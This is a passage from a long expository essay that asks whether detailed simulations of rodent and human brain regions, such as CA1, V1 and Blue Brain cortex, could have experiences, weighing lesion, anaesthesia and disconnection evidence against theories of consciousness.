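Bezaire and colleagues defended their input rate of 0.65 spikes per second by calculating that it delivers about 37,900 spikes in each theta cycle, almost exactly what they estimated for a living rat. But when Romani and colleagues analysed example data that came with the earlier paper, they counted only about 0.14 spikes per second from each source. At that rate, the model would receive about 8,200 spikes per cycle, less than a quarter of the estimate, and the argument that the input was realistic would fail. Romani's team also tried random input at rates from 0.05 to 0.60, a range that includes 0.14, and found no regular theta.

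The other reason is biological. Modellers have expected isolated CA1 to produce theta since 2009, when Romain Goutagny and colleagues reported the rhythm in hippocampal tissue removed from the brain. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, silencing the subiculum abolished theta in CA1. Romani and colleagues suggest that the subiculum may still have been attached in the earlier experiment. If so, a model of CA1 alone shouldn't produce regular theta, and the fact that Bezaire's model does would be evidence against it.

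A simpler explanation is that the larger model has no GABA-B receptors and no neurogliaform cells, which the team left out because it had no recordings of them. Bezaire's simulations lost most of their theta when either was missing. Given her results, we would expect a model like Romani's to fail, so its failure doesn't refute them. But Romani's model also includes short-term changes in synapses, which Bezaire's lacks and which might disrupt the rhythm. Adding neurogliaform cells and GABA-B receptors to the larger model would test whether their absence explains the failure.

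At least one of two very detailed models may be wrong about what CA1 does when it receives random spikes, so the number of neurons and synapses in a simulation is a poor guide to how closely it behaves like the tissue. Anyone who thinks a simulation might have experiences because it resembles a hippocampus has to say which of these models resembles one.

### What the models leave out

Romani's model lacks the direct input from the entorhinal cortex. On a common view, this input carries information about the animal's present surroundings to CA1, while CA3 supplies something more like a memory. Bezaire's model has synapses for the entorhinal input, but they receive only random spikes.

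Neither model includes CA3 or the subiculum as a region that interacts with CA1. In an animal, CA1's output can reach the entorhinal cortex and affect CA1's later input, but in both simulations, as in the Allen models of V1, the output can't affect the input.

The published simulations also don't represent any place. Diamantaki and Papoutsi say that researchers would have to add the entorhinal path, bursts of spikes in pyramidal cells and long-term changes in synapses to study place cells. According to Romani and colleagues, the model would also need spike patterns like those that CA3 and the entorhinal cortex send while a rat moves around. Without such patterns, the model's pyramidal cells can fire, but their firing doesn't indicate a location.

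Romani's model lacks long-term plasticity, an especially large omission in a model of the hippocampus. As in the Blue Brain models of cortex, its synapses change only briefly, so the network can't store a memory of anything that happens during a simulation.

Most of the data came from the dorsal part of CA1, but the team applied them to the whole area. In rodents, researchers associate the dorsal hippocampus mainly with navigation and the ventral hippocampus more with anxiety and other emotions. If any part of CA1 had experiences that felt good or bad, the ventral part would be the more obvious candidate, but the model represents it less faithfully.

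In 2024, Jeffrey Kopsick and colleagues published a full-scale network of simplified neurons based on mouse CA3, with long-term plasticity. After training, the network could recover a whole pattern of activity from part of it. CA3 pyramidal cells excite each other, so a theory that ties experience to local recurrent activity would make this network a stronger candidate for experience than the CA1 models, even though its neurons are much simpler.

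### A model of human CA1

In *Full-scale scaffold model of the human hippocampus CA1 area* (2023), Gandolfi, Mapelli and colleagues took the positions of neurons from images of a 65-year-old man's brain. Their software found about 18 million cells in his right CA1. The team couldn't distinguish neurons from glia in the images, so they picked 5.28 million positions at random to match published estimates. They labelled 4.8 million of these as pyramidal cells and the rest as inhibitory neurons.

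To connect the neurons, the team replaced their branches with simple shapes, such as cones for dendrites and tubes for pyramidal axons, and looked for overlaps. This gave about 40 billion connected pairs. They based most of the shapes on mouse neurons, enlarged by 50%, and assumed that human CA1 has similar types of inhibitory cell.

Gandolfi and colleagues ran the network only as a demonstration, with point neurons and default settings. They gave 6,706 pyramidal cells near one edge a single pulse and watched the activity spread, first across CA1 and then along its length. When they included the inhibitory neurons, the activity no longer spread along the length. Simulating a fifth of a second of activity took 162 seconds, not counting network setup.

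| | Bezaire and colleagues | Romani and colleagues | Gandolfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Rat | Rat | Human |
| Neurons | 338,740 | 456,380 | 5.28 million |
| Neuron models | Multicompartment | Multicompartment | Point neurons |
| Input | Random spikes | Spikes and currents set by the experimenter | One pulse |
| Acetylcholine | None | Added current and weaker release | None |
| Long-term plasticity | None | None | None |

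The human model of CA1 takes mainly the region's shape and cell density from human data. Its wiring is not copied from the man whose brain was imaged, and it contains none of his memories. The rat model by Romani and colleagues is much closer to living tissue in its electrical behaviour, though people might worry more about a simulated piece of human brain.

### Amnesia and experience

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of both hippocampi, along with neighbouring tissue, from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Molaison, long known to researchers as H.M., could form almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life. He might fail to recognise someone he had been talking to minutes before, but he could hold a conversation, do crosswords and describe what was in front of him.

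Later scans showed that Scoville had left the back part of each hippocampus in place. Another patient, E.P., lost essentially all of both hippocampi to a virus in 1992. His memory was at least as poor as Molaison's, yet he chatted with visitors, repeatedly told them the same stories, and walked around his neighbourhood.

The closest human counterpart to removing CA1 alone is R.B., whose brain got too little blood after heart surgery. He had trouble forming new memories until he died about five years later, but his general intelligence seemed unaffected. In 1986, Stuart Zola-Morgan, Larry Squire and David Amaral reported that he had lost CA1 neurons along the full length of both hippocampi and had little other damage that could explain his amnesia.

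Amnesic patients don't need lasting memories to report what they are experiencing now. Someone who says the tea is too hot is describing a present sensation, even if they forget the tea within ten minutes. Such reports count against the idea that these patients only seem to have continuing experience because nobody can ask them about it afterwards.

The musician Clive Wearing became profoundly amnesic after an infection in 1985. He repeatedly wrote in his diaries that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier entries. He remembered so little of his past experiences that he denied having had them, but he was awake when he wrote each entry.

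A person can therefore have experiences without CA1. As with the retina, CA1 might still have experiences of its own, but the idea that consciousness as a whole depends on the hippocampus is no longer a reason to think so.

The hippocampus seems to affect what people experience. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. Four gave much less rich descriptions than other people did, and the parts they described didn't fit together into a coherent space. The team proposed that the hippocampus helps to build both remembered and imagined scenes.

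Squire and colleagues disputed this in 2010, after finding that their own patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events in normal detail. They suspected that patients who do badly have damage elsewhere too. The results might also conflict because the patients had different amounts of hippocampus left, or because the teams scored the descriptions differently.

Two later studies from Eleanor Maguire's group, which had worked with Hassabis, tested patients without asking them to invent anything. People usually remember a photograph as showing slightly more of a scene than it did, as if they had filled in what lay beyond its edges. In 2012, Sinéad Mullally and colleagues found that patients with hippocampal damage made this mistake less and so remembered the pictures more accurately. In 2018, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues interrupted patients during quiet moments and asked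 what they were thinking about. The patients' minds wandered as often as other people's, but their thoughts were mostly factual, verbal and about the present, while other people more often pictured scenes from the past or future.

If Maguire's group is right, the hippocampus arranges material from elsewhere in the brain into scenes, and a person without a hippocampus still has experiences, but with different contents. The CA1 models can't arrange scenes this way because they receive noise, pulses or an imposed rhythm instead of that material, and their output doesn't go to a simulated cortex.

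## What happens to experience when living tissue loses its inputs, feedback or neuromodulators

A simulated patch of cortex receives no sensory input unless someone supplies it. It usually gets no feedback from other brain areas, and most models have no neuromodulators. Living brains sometimes lose one of these while the rest keeps working, as in a dream or under an anaesthetic, and people can often say afterwards whether they experienced anything. Surgeons and experimenters have also cut pieces of cortex off from almost everything at once. These cases are the best evidence we have on whether the living counterpart of a simulated brain part would feel anything.

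### Losing the senses

During dreams, changes in neuromodulators keep most sensory signals out of the cortex and stop most commands from reaching the muscles. Yet people who wake from REM sleep usually report vivid experiences.

Dreamers aren't completely cut off, since a loud noise wakes them. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, collect cases that come closer. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world well enough for surgery, yet patients may have intense and sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, a patient can become completely paralysed, lose much of the sensory input to the brain, and appear brain-dead. Many patients are confused afterwards and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while they couldn't move.

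A lack of sensory input therefore doesn't by itself rule out experience in a simulation. These cases also suggest that a brain can have experiences for a while without affecting anything outside itself. But all these people have whole brains that spent years connected to a body, and other parts of the brain still send signals to the cortex when the senses don't. When someone dreams of a face, activity probably reaches their visual cortex from areas involved in memory. A model of V1 lacks these areas and instead receives random spikes, which don't encode memories.

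### Interrupting feedback

In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh interfered with feedback to V1 using magnetic pulses, which briefly excite the neurons under the scalp. A pulse over V5, a visual area that responds to movement, makes many people see a moving flash. They followed this pulse with one over V1 that was too weak to cause a flash by itself. People then often saw the flash stand still, or saw nothing. This happened only if the second pulse came roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds after the first, about when feedback from V5 would arrive in V1.

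People also often miss a briefly shown figure if a pattern replaces it within a tenth of a second. Psychologists call this backward masking. In 2002, Victor Lamme and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys that had to find a figure against a textured background. The neurons' first response was the same with or without a mask. Later, they normally fire more for the figure than for the background, but this difference disappeared at the delays that made the figure invisible to the monkeys. Lamme's team thinks the difference depends on feedback, and that masking works by interrupting that feedback.

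Neither experiment disrupts feedback alone. A pulse over V1 disturbs all activity there, including any further signals the neurons were about to send forward. A mask triggers its own forward signals, which may compete with signals from the figure in higher areas. In 1998, Stephen Macknik and Margaret Livingstone linked backward masking to the loss of the burst that V1 neurons fire after a picture disappears, a loss that needn't involve feedback. Both kinds of experiment also rely on reports from people or monkeys, so the results would look the same if subjects had a brief experience that the interruption erased before they could report it.

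Even if feedback is the right explanation, these experiments test awareness of only one stimulus. Someone who misses the flash is still awake and may notice the hum of the machine. The results make it less likely that a model of V1 without feedback sees a flash as an animal would, but they don't show that tissue without feedback has no experience at all.

### Anaesthesia and the upper dendrites of layer 5

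Anaesthesia usually removes experience altogether, perhaps partly by blocking the effects of feedback inside individual neurons. The large pyramidal cells of layer 5 have a main dendrite that extends to the surface of the cortex, where many feedback axons end. The cell body is much deeper, so feedback arriving there makes the cell fire only if its effect travels down the dendrite.

ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* summarises an experiment that Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum published in 2020. They used light to excite the far ends of the dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons in mice. In awake mice, the cell bodies fired strongly. Three anaesthetics blocked this firing, although the light still excited the dendrites. Blocking acetylcholine receptors, blocking certain glutamate receptors, or silencing a part of the thalamus called POm had the same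 effect.

Feedback could reach a cell in this state and make little difference to what it does, so adding feedback axons to a simulation may not be enough. The Allen V1 model has passive dendrites, which can't produce the electrical events that normally carry such signals to the cell body. The Blue Brain models of cortex have active dendrites, but as published they have no acetylcholine. The larger one has fibres from POm, but in the simulations described in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* (Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters chose which of these fibres fired and used the same ones for every stimulus.

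Ketamine makes Suzuki and Larkum's result harder to interpret, because people under ketamine sometimes have vivid experiences. It was one of the three anaesthetics they used, according to *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*. Perhaps the mice got a dose at which people would experience nothing. If not, experience can survive this kind of uncoupling, at least in people.

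Anaesthetics have many effects besides uncoupling dendrites. *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia* (2026) reports that ketamine and isoflurane quieten neurons deep in the mouse brain that supply dopamine and acetylcholine. *Convergent Control of NREM Sleep and Anesthesia* (2025) describes one type of layer 5 cell in the frontal cortex that becomes more active under anaesthesia, while most other cells there become less active. The uncoupling may be a cause of unconsciousness, or it may be one of several changes that accompany it.

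Some local activity seems to change little under anaesthesia. *Translaminar recurrence from layer 5 suppresses superficial cortical layers* reports that activating layer 5 with light in mice suppressed the layers above equally strongly in awake and anaesthetised animals. Component simulations are also best at reproducing local recurrent activity. Ecker and colleagues found that neurons firing late in the model's response depended more on recurrent connections, and less on the thalamus, than those firing early. A model can evidently have working local circuits of this kind and still represent tissue no more awake than that of a mouse anaesthetised with urethane.

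### The same wiring, awake and unconscious

Falling asleep or being given an anaesthetic changes the drive the cortex receives from deeper structures, but not which neurons connect to which. *Catecholamine modulation*, the 2026 study of mice, stimulated V1 and measured how strongly a frontal area responded. Making dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain more active strengthened the response, and making them less active weakened it.

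In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) roused two anaesthetised macaques by sending electrical pulses into the thalamus. They kept the monkeys under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours, then stimulated the thalamus in 261 separate bouts. When the stimulation worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached with their arms and reacted more to a toe pinch. These signs faded when the pulses stopped.

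The electrodes had to be near the centre of the central lateral nucleus, which receives signals from the brainstem and exchanges signals with the frontal and parietal cortex. Stimulation worked reliably only at 50 pulses a second. At that rate, 55 of 226 bouts clearly roused the monkey, with an average score of 4.7 on the team's arousal scale, compared with 0.8 for the other bouts. The success rate was low partly because the team varied the depth of the electrodes to find out where stimulation worked.

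The team also recorded from 845 neurons. In the cortex, only deep-layer neurons fired less during sleep and anaesthesia than during waking. Successful stimulation made deep neurons in the parietal area fire more and restored coordinated activity, both between the deep and upper layers and along a feedback route from frontal to parietal cortex. Thalamic drive and feedback are therefore hard to study separately, because losing one weakens the other.

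Patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes, so eye opening isn't proof of experience. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022) also roused anaesthetised monkeys and found more activity in their frontal and parietal cortex. They used responses to sounds as a further test of awareness. But they didn't run that test while stimulating a different part of the thalamus, as *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out, so it's less clear that the stimulation site made the difference.

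Stimulating the thalamus can also have the opposite effect. According to the review *Thalamus and consciousness* (2025), stimulating the central lateral nucleus of an awake monkey at some frequencies produced episodes like absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding. This suggests that the timing of the input matters as well as the amount, but modellers usually adjust substitute input until average firing rates look realistic.

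### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Igor Timofeev and colleagues cut the fibres beneath pieces of cortex in cats, leaving the pieces with almost no outside input. Bayne and colleagues report that neurons in pieces of 10 by 6 millimetres became active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds. In pieces of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of a whole fold of cortex, the neurons produced a slow wave about once a second, as in dreamless sleep. Larger pieces have more recurrent excitation to set off the next wave.

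The 2015 Blue Brain column covers about 0.14 square millimetres of cortical surface, less than a four-hundredth of the area of the smaller piece. Living tissue of that size would presumably be even less active than that piece if nobody stimulated it. Even if it were artificially supplied with current or spikes, it would resemble known cases of experience less than a dreaming brain does.

Bayne and colleagues argue that we shouldn't dismiss the possibility of experience in isolated tissue. They call a conscious system an "island of awareness" if the senses can't shape its experiences and it can't express them through movement. Their argument starts from people who have lost sensory input, control of their muscles or, temporarily, both. We know some of these people had experiences because they later said so, but being able to say so later doesn't seem to be what made them conscious at the time.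 If it isn't, a brain that could never be reconnected might have experiences too.

Three candidates for experience in isolated brain tissue are brains kept alive outside the body, hemispheres disconnected by surgery, and organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues restored some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death, but saw no coordinated activity across the brain. The fluid they used contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the result doesn't show what such a brain could do without the drug.

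The argument is strongest for a whole brain, weaker for a hemisphere and weakest for a small patch. This is because the people in the original examples lost contact with the world while their brain areas remained in contact with each other, whereas a small patch also loses contact with other brain areas.

Detecting an island would also be difficult. Bayne and colleagues suggest stimulating the tissue and measuring how complex its response is. In people, complex responses across many brain areas are associated with being conscious, even during dreams. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen reply that a scale developed on people may not work on other systems. For example, a body temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a person but normal for many birds. We would need reports from islands to recalibrate the scale for them, and we can't get such reports.

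Bayne and colleagues answered that we face the same problem with animals, and that isolated brain tissue at least consists of neurons, like the brains researchers tested the measure on. The second point doesn't apply to simulations, which aren't made of neurons. Researchers could easily calculate the complexity of a simulated response, but a high score would mean little unless digital systems can have experiences.

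### Slow waves in a disconnected hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy with hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects the damaged half of the brain. They cut the connections between that half's cortex and the rest of the brain, including the thalamus and brainstem, but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The child remains conscious with the other half, but can't say whether the disconnected half experiences anything.

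Two earlier brain-scan studies found that areas of the disconnected cortex still became active together in familiar patterns. One team thought this suggested reduced consciousness, while the other thought it might indicate an island of awareness. But the same patterns can persist in coma and deep sleep.

For *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and again about seven months to three years later. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three.

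The team's main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the signal's power falls as frequency rises. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if the exponent is −2, and to an eighth if it is −3. A more negative exponent means that slow activity makes up more of the signal.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared the children's exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a recording. Values in the disconnected cortex fell between those of N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while values in the other half of the brain stayed close to waking levels.

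The more likely cause of the slow waves is the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem. Losing contact with the other hemisphere probably didn't cause them, because the healthy hemisphere lost that contact too and didn't slow significantly. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* also reports that split-brain patients don't start sleeping with one hemisphere at a time.

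Slow waves are evidence against experience because neurons fall silent together during them, which interrupts communication between brain areas. People are also less likely to report a dream if their brain activity was mostly slow just before they woke. In a survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience after about 70 percent of awakenings from deep sleep (N3).

That leaves about 30 percent with some experience, but we can't apply this figure to a disconnected hemisphere, because a sleeper's thalamus and brainstem can still briefly rouse the cortex. Signals from these regions seem to cause large, steep slow waves, which go with reports of dreaming. Small, shallow waves seem to arise within the cortex and go with reports of no experience. The disconnected cortex produced waves more like the second kind, though the team would need more electrodes to be sure.

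Slow waves don't prove that experience is absent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. In mice, *Complexity of cortical wave patterns of the wake mouse cortex* found that waves of 1 to 4 hertz made up 67.5 percent of the power in fully awake animals and 70.2 percent under light anaesthesia. These figures show that slow activity alone can be a poor guide, though they come from voltage imaging of pyramidal cells and aren't directly comparable with scalp recordings. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of wakeful activity, and the children's damaged hemispheres were already somewhat slow before surgery.

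The disconnected hemisphere seems unlikely to have experiences on this evidence, though Colombo and colleagues say only that the evidence is consistent with absent or reduced awareness. Even a damaged human hemisphere has hundreds of times as many neurons as the simulation of the whole mouse cortex. Its areas can still send each other feedback, and it developed in a child with a body. If these advantages don't keep the hemisphere in a wakeful state, a simulated cortex is unlikely to reach one through size and feedback alone.

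Modellers can, however, remove slow waves by changing one parameter, as the Blue Brain team did with the simulated calcium level. Whether this makes experience more likely depends on why slow waves and unconsciousness go together. If the silent periods in slow waves themselves prevent experience, removing them eliminates an obstacle. If slow waves are mainly a sign that the thalamus and brainstem are missing, removing the waves doesn't make experience more likely, because the model still lacks those structures.

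### Adding the missing inputs to a model

Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues (2023) added several of these inputs at once in *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*. They simulated a cylinder of mouse motor cortex, 300 micrometres across, with more than 10,000 neurons. The model receives artificial spikes that represent input from two parts of the thalamus and five other areas of cortex (including the areas for touch).

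The model also represents noradrenaline, through its effect on one current in the layer 5 cells that send signals towards the spinal cord. This current affects how the cells combine their inputs, and noradrenaline reduces it. For "quiet wakefulness", the team set the current's conductance to 75 percent and capped all seven inputs at 5 spikes a second. For "movement", they lowered the conductance to 25 percent and let the input from the motor part of the thalamus rise to 10 spikes a second.

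With these changes, the model's average firing rate in the lower part of layer 5 rose from 4.1 to 6.9 spikes a second. In mice that started to move, it rose from 5.9 to 8.4. The firing rate of cells that project towards the spinal cord rose much more in the model, from 1.5 to 11.9, but the mouse recordings included only three such cells, and two of them fired less during movement.

Nothing moves in the simulation. In a mouse, noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus whose activity changes when something startles or interests the animal. In the model, the conductance stays at 25 percent until the experimenters change it, regardless of what the simulated neurons do.

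Bayne and colleagues distinguish between two roles that deeper brain structures might play in experience. If these structures merely put the cortex into a state in which it can have experiences, an artificial replacement might work just as well, as a cigarette can start a forest fire just as lightning can. If their activity is itself part of what produces experience, the replacement would leave out a necessary part.

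The monkey experiments give some support to the first possibility. Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated the thalamus with pulses at a fixed rate, regardless of what the animal's brain was doing, and the animal still woke up. But the thalamus was alive and could exchange signals with the cortex, so the experiments don't show that a fixed signal could replace it.

Bayne and colleagues suggest that brainstem systems might only set the state of the cortex, while parts of the thalamus that link distant areas might be part of the basis of experience. If so, a fixed level of noradrenaline could adequately replace brainstem input over a few seconds of simulation, but spikes prepared in advance couldn't replace those parts of the thalamus, because they never respond to the cortex.

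The table below compares the main published versions of the models. "Present" means the model receives the same input as its living counterpart, or calculates the process itself. "Imitated" means modellers supply a substitute, such as prepared spikes or a fixed setting. A film shown to a retina model therefore counts as present, while the substitute for signals from the thalamus in a V1 model counts as imitated. For CA1, sensory drive includes any spikes sent along its main input fibres. Noise or current that replaces all outside input at once doesn't count as feedback. Plasticity means lasting changes in synapses during a simulation.

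| Model | Sensory drive | Internal recurrence | Feedback from other areas | Neuromodulators | Plasticity | Loop through body or world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain column (2015) | Imitated | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Larger Blue Brain model (2026) | Imitated | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Allen V1 (2020) | Imitated | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
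| Allen V1, revised to study sinks and sources | Imitated | Present | Imitated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whole mouse cortex (2025) | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mouse motor cortex (2023) | Imitated | Present | Imitated | Imitated | Absent | Absent |
| Virtual Retina | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Trained retina network, recurrent version | Present | Imitated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
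| Single mouse ganglion cell | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rat CA1 (2016) | Imitated | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rat CA1 (2024) | Imitated | Present | Absent | Imitated | Absent | Absent |
| Human CA1 (2023) | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

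## What theories of consciousness imply for each model

Theories of consciousness disagree about what experience requires, and so about how much it matters that the models lack feedback, neuromodulators or a body. This section assumes, for now, that a digital model could have experiences, and checks whether the models meet each theory's conditions. Most of the models clearly fail most of the conditions. But recurrent processing theory requires much less than its rivals, and the simulated visual cortex arguably meets its conditions.

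### A checklist from several theories

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) restates the conditions of several neuroscientific theories in computational terms, giving 14 "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. Butlin, Long and colleagues preferred these to behavioural tests because developers can train an AI system to imitate a conscious person. The indicators can also be applied to the brain models, even though a simulated patch of cortex has no behaviour to test.

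The method assumes, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. It leaves out integrated information theory, which is incompatible with that assumption.

A system can have some indicators and lack others, and Butlin and colleagues set no threshold for counting it as conscious. Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory, and some groups of indicators are sufficient according to a theory. They claim only that a system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious. How much more likely depends on how closely the system's functions resemble those the theory describes, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how plausible functionalism is. The later journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also treats indicators as evidence that should change how confident someone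 is that a system is conscious.

If a theory is right that four conditions are all necessary for experience, a system that meets only three has no experience at all, rather than being three-quarters conscious. Meeting three is a reason to think the system might have experiences only because the theory may be wrong about the fourth. Someone who is 80 percent sure that all four are necessary should give the system at most a 20 percent chance of experience, even assuming that the theory is otherwise correct.

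Counting indicators can also mislead, because some are very easy to meet. For example, one requires input modules that use recurrence, and Butlin and colleagues say existing AI systems clearly have them.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into a theory about neurons. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" that holds very little at once and broadcasts its contents to all the other systems. If you hear your name across a noisy room, you can turn round, remember it and mention it to someone, because the information has reached the systems for movement, memory and speech.

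Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four indicators:

- The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
- It has a workspace of limited capacity, so information has to compete to get in.
- The workspace makes its contents available to every module.
- What gets attention depends on the system's current state, so it can call on its modules one after another to carry out a complex task.

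The Blue Brain column, the Allen V1 models, the retina models and the CA1 models each represent at most one of the specialised modules, so they have no other modules to broadcast to.

The simulation of the whole mouse cortex does better, with 86 regions that exchange signals. But a region of a mouse's brain is specialised partly because of the signals it receives and what it has learned from them, and the published simulation has neither detailed sensory input nor learning. It is also unclear whether anything in the simulation works as a bottleneck.

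Dehaene expects information to enter the workspace through "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads to distant areas and sustains itself once a stimulus is strong enough. Researchers could look for this by slowly strengthening the input to one simulated area and checking whether distant areas respond all at once instead of gradually. A sudden response would be some evidence of ignition, but far from enough, because the 2015 Blue Brain column also produces an all-or-nothing wave, under conditions that resemble tissue in a dish, and does not broadcast it to any other system. Researchers would also have to present two stimuli and find that they compete, with the winner affecting what the other areas do next.

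The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* gives a similar warning about the "global effect", a brain response to unexpected changes in a longer pattern of sounds. The effect works as a sign of consciousness in human adults, but finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness.

### Higher-order theories and attention schema theory

On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. A person might register a red light and brake without any experience of it. In David Rosenthal's version, experiencing the red light also requires a thought, roughly "I am seeing red". Some computational versions instead require a monitor that classifies activity in the sensory areas as either a reliable sign of something in the world or noise.

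The Allen V1 model receives some spikes from filters that respond to a film and others that are random, but no part of the model estimates which are which. An experimenter could train a separate program to tell them apart, but that program would be monitoring the model from outside.

The same model arguably has two of the four higher-order indicators. One is "generative, top-down or noisy" perception, and the modellers added a lot of noise. The other is coding in which similar stimuli produce similar activity, and stripes at 45 and 50 degrees activate many of the same simulated neurons. The model lacks the remaining two, the monitor and a system of beliefs and actions that relies on it. Because higher-order theories are about self-monitoring, they give almost no reason to expect experience in a model that monitors nothing, even if it has two of the indicators.

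The simulation of the whole mouse cortex includes frontal areas, where some higher-order theorists would expect to find the monitor. Evidence for it would be frontal neurons whose firing tracked the reliability of activity in V1, along with other areas that used this signal. The announcements describe no such evidence.

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory also requires a kind of self-representation. The brain controls an arm using a simplified model of the arm, and Graziano proposes that it controls attention in the same way. In his theory, when people say they are aware of something, they are describing what the model of attention contains. The corresponding indicator is a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and helps to control it.

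Neurons in the V1 models compete by inhibiting each other, which someone might call a crude form of attention. Nothing in the models represents this competition or predicts its outcome, so they fail the condition, as do the other models.

### Theories based on the brainstem and the body

In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that basic consciousness doesn't need a cortex. Part of his evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing from birth. Many of these children are awake for much of the day, smile, and respond differently to familiar people than to strangers. Merker proposed that the upper brainstem combines information about the animal's surroundings, its body's needs and its possible next actions, and that this is enough for experience. Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms also placed the source of experience in the upper brainstem,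 but emphasised feelings such as thirst, which help an animal regulate its body.

The evidence is hard to interpret because the children can't describe any experience, some have remnants of cortex, and unconscious processes might produce some of their responses. But if these theorists are right, researchers have simulated the wrong part of the brain. None of the models has a brainstem, or a body whose condition could get better or worse. The mouse motor cortex model has a setting for noradrenaline, but it represents only one effect of a brainstem nucleus and performs none of the functions Merker describes.

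*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the indicator approach to theories of this kind, which tie consciousness to being a living organism. Butlin and colleagues list two related indicators, agency and embodiment. One of their case studies is an AI system that controls a virtual rodent's body. Its network does not resemble a rat's brain in detail, but it chooses actions and receives their results, which the Blue Brain models never do. It is therefore a better candidate for consciousness on these two indicators than the most detailed simulation of rat cortex. However, it lacks the kind of bodily needs that Panksepp and Solms consider important.

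### The case for simulated visual cortex

When light from an object reaches the eyes, signals travel forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second. On the way, neurons pick out edges, motion and even categories such as "face". Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, thinks this happens unconsciously. In his view, experience begins when signals also travel back and sideways, so that the separate features combine into one organised scene. He thinks experience doesn't require attention, a workspace or the ability to report what was seen.

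This makes Lamme's theory the best basis for arguing that a simulated piece of cortex has experiences. The Allen V1 model has no frontal lobes, memory or speech, but on Lamme's theory a person's visual experience doesn't depend on them. The model does have many recurrent connections, arranged roughly as they are in a mouse. If recurrent activity in visual cortex is sufficient for visual experience, and the model reproduces that activity, then the model has visual experiences.

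The argument doesn't distinguish carefully enough between recurrent activity in general and the kind Lamme has in mind. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, attributes the conscious stage to "recurrent (feedback, or re-entrant) cortico-cortical connections". Recurrent signals can travel between areas or stay within one, and the V1 model itself produces only those that stay within one.

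Experiments with a hidden square, like the masking study in the previous section, suggest what each kind contributes. The square consists of short lines that slant one way, on a background of lines that slant the other way. A neuron in V1 responds to only a few of these lines, so researchers can show it the same lines twice, once as part of the square and once as part of the background. The late part of the neuron's response is stronger when the lines belong to the square, and the lines themselves can't explain that difference.

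In 1998, Lamme and colleagues found that anaesthesia removed this later difference in monkeys but left the neurons' preference for certain angles intact. When the researchers damaged higher visual areas, V1 still responded more strongly at the edges of the square, but no longer across its interior. Local connections seem to be enough to detect the edges, but treating the interior as part of a single object seems to require feedback from higher areas.

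A 2021 study in mice found a similar result. When Lisa Kirchberger and colleagues silenced higher visual areas, V1's responses to figure and background differed less. When they silenced V1 after its first response, the mice became worse at detecting the figure. Some difference between the responses remained without the higher areas, so V1 may produce part of it alone. Still, a model of V1 that doesn't exchange signals with those areas lacks much of what Lamme's theory requires. The feedback in the study of current sinks and sources was prepared in advance, so it doesn't provide that exchange.

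### Whether the simulated activity organises a scene

Butlin and colleagues take two indicators from recurrent processing theory. One is recurrence, which is easy to satisfy. The other is that the system forms "organised, integrated perceptual representations", which is closer to what Lamme cares about.
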